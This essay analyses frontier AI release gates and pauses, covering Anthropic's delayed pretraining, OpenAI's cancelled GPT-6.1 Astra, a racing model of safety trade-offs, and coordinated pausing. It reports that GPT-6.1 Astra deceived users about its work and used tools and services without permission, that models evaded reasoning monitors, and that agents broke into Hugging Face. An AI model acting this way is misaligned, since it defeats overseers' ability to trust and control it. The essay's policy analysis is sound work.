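In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after it released a model of the same class to everyone. Attackers therefore probably had no close substitute for most of the time that Anthropic held back. If it had waited until October, each additional month would have protected people less, because *s* rises as rivals catch up. The early weeks of a leader's delay thus protect people more than the late ones,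 provided that defenders are ready to use them.

A chief executive's list of decisions in defense of his company naturally leaves out the times it chose speed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the near term, but adds that sometimes it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision. The nine decisions listed are good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but they can't establish how often it refuses to.

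### Three decisions in one announcement

Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed three separate decisions, which many news reports conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens with a paused release and limits on employees' use, then reports that researchers will have six more weeks to work on the safeguards. But the six-week delay applies to the start of training. A customer who read only the first few paragraphs might expect a new model in January, which is the earliest that Anthropic will begin training one.

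Anthropic delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, as described earlier. It moved pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment first.

**General release.** Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. According to the passage Johnson quotes, the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic believes more capable models require. Eadicicco (2026) reported this decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so the headlines about a paused release and about delayed training could both be right.

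The company had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model. It limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

The three decisions protect against different risks. Better classifiers make it harder for customers to misuse a finished model, but do nothing if a thief copies the weights. Limits on internal use reduce the damage a badly behaved model can do inside the company. Postponing pretraining is the only one that delays the creation of the dangerous model, which also prevents theft of its weights in the meantime.

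#### What six weeks of pretraining are worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, instead measures how much the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The group's model gives a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and the better methods they develop can go into the later run.

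These estimates are compatible because a company can give up a good part of its lead while delaying AI worldwide by only a couple of days. That is a poor trade if the purpose is to slow AI down. But if the purpose is to have better security in place before there is anything to steal, the two or three days hardly matter, and the delay is worthwhile only if Anthropic improves its security by January.

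There is some evidence that Anthropic is trying to raise *k* as well as *t*. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 of the technical staff it is moving to safety and security work come from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. They would otherwise be making the models more capable. However, engineers who are new to alignment research may need much of the six weeks to become useful at it.

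Outsiders have little way to check whether a pause changes what a company would have done anyway. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the pause is "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and already been about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training. Another reader answers that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. That is a reasonable guess about deliberate fraud, but it is less reassuring if the pause is genuine and happens to fall at a convenient time, because employees would have nothing to report. The outside evaluators now embedded at Anthropic, from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, are better placed to find out how the company used its computers in December.

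The cost is also uncertain. Nolan reports that Anthropic's current products are unaffected and that its shares rose on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to be a disaster, although they may have been reacting to other things in the essay, such as the hint of how powerful the next model will be. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, the invented figure used earlier for the cost of delay, each week of waiting would cost about $130 million. With *k* at 0.2 and no rivals, six weeks is then the best wait if the expected loss is about $2.2 billion, for example a 2% chance of $108 billion in damage, which is roughly the damage done by the costliest American hurricanes. Someone who thinks the theft or misbehaviour of the next model could be that bad, and that likely, should find the delay about right, while someone who fears much worse should find it too short.

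#### Waiting after each model

Lifland expects more from the experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help improve its successors. His group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, the range Amodei proposes for the law, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

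Those figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the longer ones are for a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The comparison still makes sense, because the company postpones pretraining only once but would wait 14 days after each new model, and each wait delays every later model.

Lifland doesn't think either measure comes close to what is needed. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. The disagreement is largely about *k*. Anthropic's delays are about the right length if a few months of hard work can make a powerful model safe, but six weeks changes almost nothing if researchers are many years from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

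### Dates and conditions

A developer that doesn't know how long a repair will take should delay the release until the repair works. Only some of these delays had a stated condition like this.

| Delay | Length | Stated condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before release | About seven months | None published |
| OpenAI's pause in training models for deployment | Two weeks | None; the company reported the work afterwards |
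| OpenAI's slowdown on Astra | Open | The right safeguards are in place |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Open | Safeguards validated and more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic's pause in training over the summer | Several weeks | None; the company reported the work afterwards |
| General release of Mythos-class models | February to June | Stronger cyber safeguards |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | November to January at the earliest | A date, which leaders may extend if dissatisfied |
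| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Open | Misuse classifiers reach the required standard |
| Full internal use of an Anthropic model | Open | None specific; limits applied during further testing |

OpenAI's condition for its largest training run is among the more informative because it describes the evidence the company wanted. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company said it would first train and test at a smaller scale "to assess model behavior, validate our safeguards, and establish more evidence of alignment". But none of the conditions in the table, including this one, specifies what result would be good enough, and in each case the company that wants to proceed also decides whether it may.

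A date is cruder but, like the 14-day wait, much easier to check. Given the state of the science, Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments about whether a model is safe enough. For now he would rather slow the industry with limits on the computing power used for AI research than make each step wait for proof of safety. He has a point about enforcement, but a rule based only on time or computing power will also delay a company that has already fixed the problem, and let through one that has only waited.

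In January, Anthropic could combine an earliest start date, which it already has, with a test of the security it says the delay will provide. An outside team would get an ordinary employee's access and several weeks to try to copy a set of dummy weights. If the team succeeded, the start would move to February.

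## Do release gates hold under pressure from rivals and revenue?

The test with dummy weights would be useful only if Anthropic postponed its start date after a failure, even while its rivals kept training. A company that fails its own test always has a reason to lower the standard, and that reason gets stronger when a competitor is about to launch.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

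A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

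*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. If all abilities are public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. So at *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster.

The table applies the model's formulas to *μ* = 2, where the largest possible difference in ability counts for twice as much as dropping all precautions.

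| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any ability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if all abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, except that adding teams can lower it when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

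In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' ability, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. Most advocates of transparency want teams to be able to inspect each other's precautions and offer to match them. The model leaves out that possibility, so its result is not a clear argument against publishing test results.

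### Where today's companies differ

The model has a single race with one winner. Today several companies sell similar models and replace them every few weeks, so a company that loses one round loses some customers and can try again. That should make it less willing to take risks to win. The exception is a company whose leaders believe that the first superintelligence will decide the whole contest, because they think they are in the race the model describes.

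Precautions also don't always slow a company down. Some safety work improves the product, such as preventing an agent from deleting customers' files. And the model leaves out regulators, employees and journalists, any of whom can make a shortcut harm the company that takes it.

In other respects the model is too optimistic. Its teams suffer the full disaster they cause, while a real company can't lose more than it is worth. Only the winner's AI can do damage in the model, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. (OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026).)

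The percentages in the table therefore don't estimate anything about real companies, but the mechanism may still be right. Armstrong and colleagues describe each team repeatedly lowering its precautions slightly in response to the others. If that happens in practice, we would expect companies to weaken their gates in small steps and give their rivals as the reason.

### The death in Tempe

The best-documented case of a company trading safety for speed comes from self-driving cars. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment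 and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber installed a tablet that made recording easier and cut the crew to one. Uber told investigators that the smaller crew let it run more test cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of protection.

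Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When Uber's own software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second in case of a false alarm. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash by then, the software didn't brake hard even to reduce the impact.

The software also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers on a closed course, so it knew that people crossed like this, but it left the operator to handle the hazard and then made her job harder.

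Each of these decisions had a technical or operational reason, but nobody seems to have been responsible for judging their combined effect. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also did the work of a safety manager, so the person responsible for keeping the cars on the road was also supposed to judge whether they should be there. A release gate before the unit cut the crew would have required someone to show that one person could stay alert alone.

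Uber stopped its road tests for nine months after the crash. It then put a second person back in each car and changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay on. Uber could probably have taken both steps before anyone died. In a simulation of the crash, Uber's newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

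Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, blamed an organisation that "unfortunately did not make safety the top priority". The case is good evidence that a company will give up safeguards to test faster. It is weaker evidence that competition made the company do so, because the investigators did not try to measure the pressure from rival carmakers.

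### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test models, instead of the months it once gave them. Some testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the paper that certain dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient. It surely had, but automation mostly speeds up existing tests, and people still need time to discover dangers nobody has thought of. In 2026, Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra.

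Some safety reports have also been late, missing or incomplete. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because the company did not consider it a frontier model. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version.

A company that publishes its test report after launch may have finished the tests beforehand and been slow to write them up. But its first customers use the model before they can see the results, and a company that expects no one to read the results before launch has less reason to delay the launch until they are in.

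### Promises with exceptions

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024.

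A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, a strict filter annoys customers and stops few attacks. But the risk can grow a lot if companies use this argument repeatedly. If each adjustment raises the overall risk by 10%, which a company might well call small, ten adjustments by various companies raise it to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). If OpenAI announces each adjustment, as it has promised, outsiders will at least be able to count them.

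In February 2026, Anthropic made its pledge to pause conditional. It now promises to delay mainly if it has a clear lead, or if its leading rivals also have strong protections. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone, and that AI was advancing too fast for one company to bind itself alone.

Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, found the change understandable but took it as a bad sign about how prepared the world was. He worried that, without sharp thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

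Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence for the racing model, because a company said openly that its rivals had changed what it was willing to promise. He may also be right that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. By February 2026 the pledge was much closer to constraining the company, which met its threshold for automated research that November. Under the old rule, it would have had to have the required safeguards in place by then or stop.

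In its favour, Anthropic then delayed its next training run although nothing obliged it to, so it evidently kept some willingness to stop after dropping the obligation. But customers and regulators can't plan around that willingness, because the company's leaders may reconsider it every month.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest recent evidence that gates can hold comes from OpenAI. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. The day before the conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day.

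Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. First, it scored poorly on alignment tests and showed "higher levels of deception", such as hiding what it had or hadn't done during a task. Second, it had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe, according to the passage Reece (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*.

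These faults are worse together. A prescription agent with both might change a patient's dose without approval and then tell the doctor it had only checked the patient's records. GPT-6.1 Astra was also supposed to be much better at working without human help, so its users would have been watching it less.

Another reason for caution was OpenAI's earlier report, in its safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers told them to. If a successor deceives people more often and can also keep the deception out of its written reasoning, its developer will find the deception harder to detect.

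OpenAI made the decision itself, and Jackson describes it as "seemingly unilateral". The company said it would focus on making future models safer. NPR described the decision as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, with reservations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. He also warned that agents working in groups can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, so a disregard for limits could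 spread among them.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined the faults it named. He also warned that a developer can train a model until it passes the tests it failed, yet the underlying problem may remain, so he wants evidence that any improvement extends beyond those tests.

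OpenAI's next releases came quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | A cheaper model close to GPT-6 Astra in ability |
| Late October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Another model of the 6.1 series |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | A new top model and a new everyday model |

Schenck's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (2026) reported the first of these launches a day after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* puts the model's price at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Ignoring warnings and deceiving users are close to the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

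Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Early testers complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed its last-minute improvements. Anyone assessing the new model should therefore ask which version OpenAI tested for safety, and how that version did on the tests that its cancelled predecessor failed.

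### How much the cancellation cost

The cancellation left OpenAI without a new top model for 17 to 47 days, depending on which day in October it had planned to launch, though it had a cheap substitute on sale almost immediately. The delay was a real loss because, as Reece notes, Anthropic was attracting customers at the time with the price and quality of its Opus 5.5 model. But the delay did not come close to threatening OpenAI's survival.

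The model's faults would also have hurt sales, since a business that pays an agent to work unsupervised doesn't want it to lie about the work. OpenAI's safety and sales staff may therefore have wanted the same thing, and the case doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that mainly endangers other people, such as one that is very good at hacking.

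OpenAI faced a similar test in August with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Axios reports that OpenAI at first said it "cannot rule out" critical abilities. It later concluded that the model had them. OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

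OpenAI then launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying customers. It let only trusted testers use the model's most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So the gate changed the terms of the release and probably its date, but most customers still got the model less than a month after the warning.

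Companies may be more careful when they can't reverse a release. In July 2025, OpenAI was a week from launching its first open-weight model in years when it postponed the release to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). As part of the testing, OpenAI trained the model for misuse, as an attacker might. It published the weights in early August.

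### What outsiders get to see

Counting these cases gives a biased estimate of how often gates hold. A company that cancels a release can look good by saying so, as OpenAI did in an interview with its head of safety. But companies have no reason to announce that they shortened a test, so the public usually finds out from a leak, if at all. The details of Uber's decisions became public because someone died and federal investigators examined the company.

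Suppose a company faces ten hard release decisions, holds firm in five and gives way in five. It announces four of its successes, and one of its failures leaks. From those five cases, the public concludes that the gate works 80% of the time, when it works half the time.

The bias can also run the other way. A developer may drop a dangerous model early in testing and never mention it, because the public didn't know the model existed. This problem affects published policies less, since anyone can compare the old text with the new. Anthropic's critics could therefore discuss its rewrite the day it appeared. It would be unfair to treat a company as less safe merely because it retreats in public.

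The remedy is for companies to log every gate decision before they know the outcome, including the criterion, the test results, and who approved any exception and why. An embedded evaluator could check the log and publish each year how many models failed a criterion and how many of those the company released anyway. These counts would not reveal anything useful to a competitor.

### Stopping together

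Much of the pressure on a release gate comes from the penalty a developer faces for stopping alone. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 was an attempt to remove that penalty, on the principle that developers should slow down together. Slowing down together is hard even if every company would prefer it, as a small example shows.

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause. A pause costs $200 million in delayed sales. If only one company pauses, another $800 million of its business moves to the rival. Each pause also reduces the danger, and that reduction is worth $250 million to each company. The table shows the first company's result using these invented figures.

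| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | +$300 million | −$750 million |
| Company continues | +$1,050 million | 0 |

Two rival companies do better if both pause than if neither does. But each earns more by continuing, whatever the other does, so a statement of good intentions won't keep them to a pause. An agreement works only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds $750 million, or $1.5 billion if a violator has only an even chance of being caught. The White House Accord, which six companies signed the day after the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, has no penalty.

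*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause related work too. They then study the danger together and resume when adequate safeguards are ready. The arrangement could rest on public pressure, contracts between the companies, a shared auditor, or law.

If AI developers agreed to pause together whenever one of them found a danger, the company that found it could stop without losing its lead to the others. But a developer that fears a pause may test less thoroughly, and one that has fallen behind may be quick to report a danger that stops the leaders. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back products.

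The scheme also suits some dangers better than others. If one company's model can design a new virus, its rivals' models will probably be able to do so soon, so all of them have good reason to stop. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in how it behaved, and they may have come from something particular in its training, so Anthropic and Google could reasonably have run OpenAI's tests on their own models and carried on if the models passed.

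In the racing model, sharing test results creates a problem because it also shows every company how close its rivals are. An auditor shared by all the companies could avoid this by telling a company's rivals only that a pause is due and what kind of danger to look for.

Barez sees "real momentum" for a slowdown and for agreement among frontier developers, but thinks they still have to work out how to use a pause. In the same Science Media Centre article, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield says that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and he wants governments to set enforceable limits.

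### Whether good practice spreads

Dario Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a good safety practice puts pressure on its competitors to follow. If he is right, competition undoes some of the damage it causes. The racing model cannot capture this effect because it leaves out the customers, employees and regulators who could reward a careful company.

The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed so far. Eleven other companies wrote scaling policies after Anthropic did, but governments had also asked for such policies, and companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write them. The low scores in SaferAI's comparison also suggest that many companies copied the format and left out the demanding parts.

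The 2026 pauses are just as ambiguous. Anthropic announced its summer pause about two weeks after OpenAI's, while both companies were preparing to go public, as Axios reported. Anthropic may have felt pressure to match OpenAI, but its own models' attacks on real companies would have been reason enough to pause.

Some evidence suggests that competition can also discourage caution. Rivals use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it, and some of OpenAI's users threatened to leave when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies also wrote exceptions for rivals' behaviour into their policies, which suggests that weaker practices can spread through competition.

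A fair test would use a practice that puts a company at a disadvantage, that no law requires, and that one company adopted before any incident forced the others to act. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors nearly meets these conditions. The result would support Amodei if OpenAI and Google adopted a similar wait by the end of 2027 and kept to it when a competitor was ahead. It would count against him if they adopted one only after a law or an accident, if their wait had so many exceptions that it never delayed anything, or if Anthropic dropped its own because no other company had adopted one.
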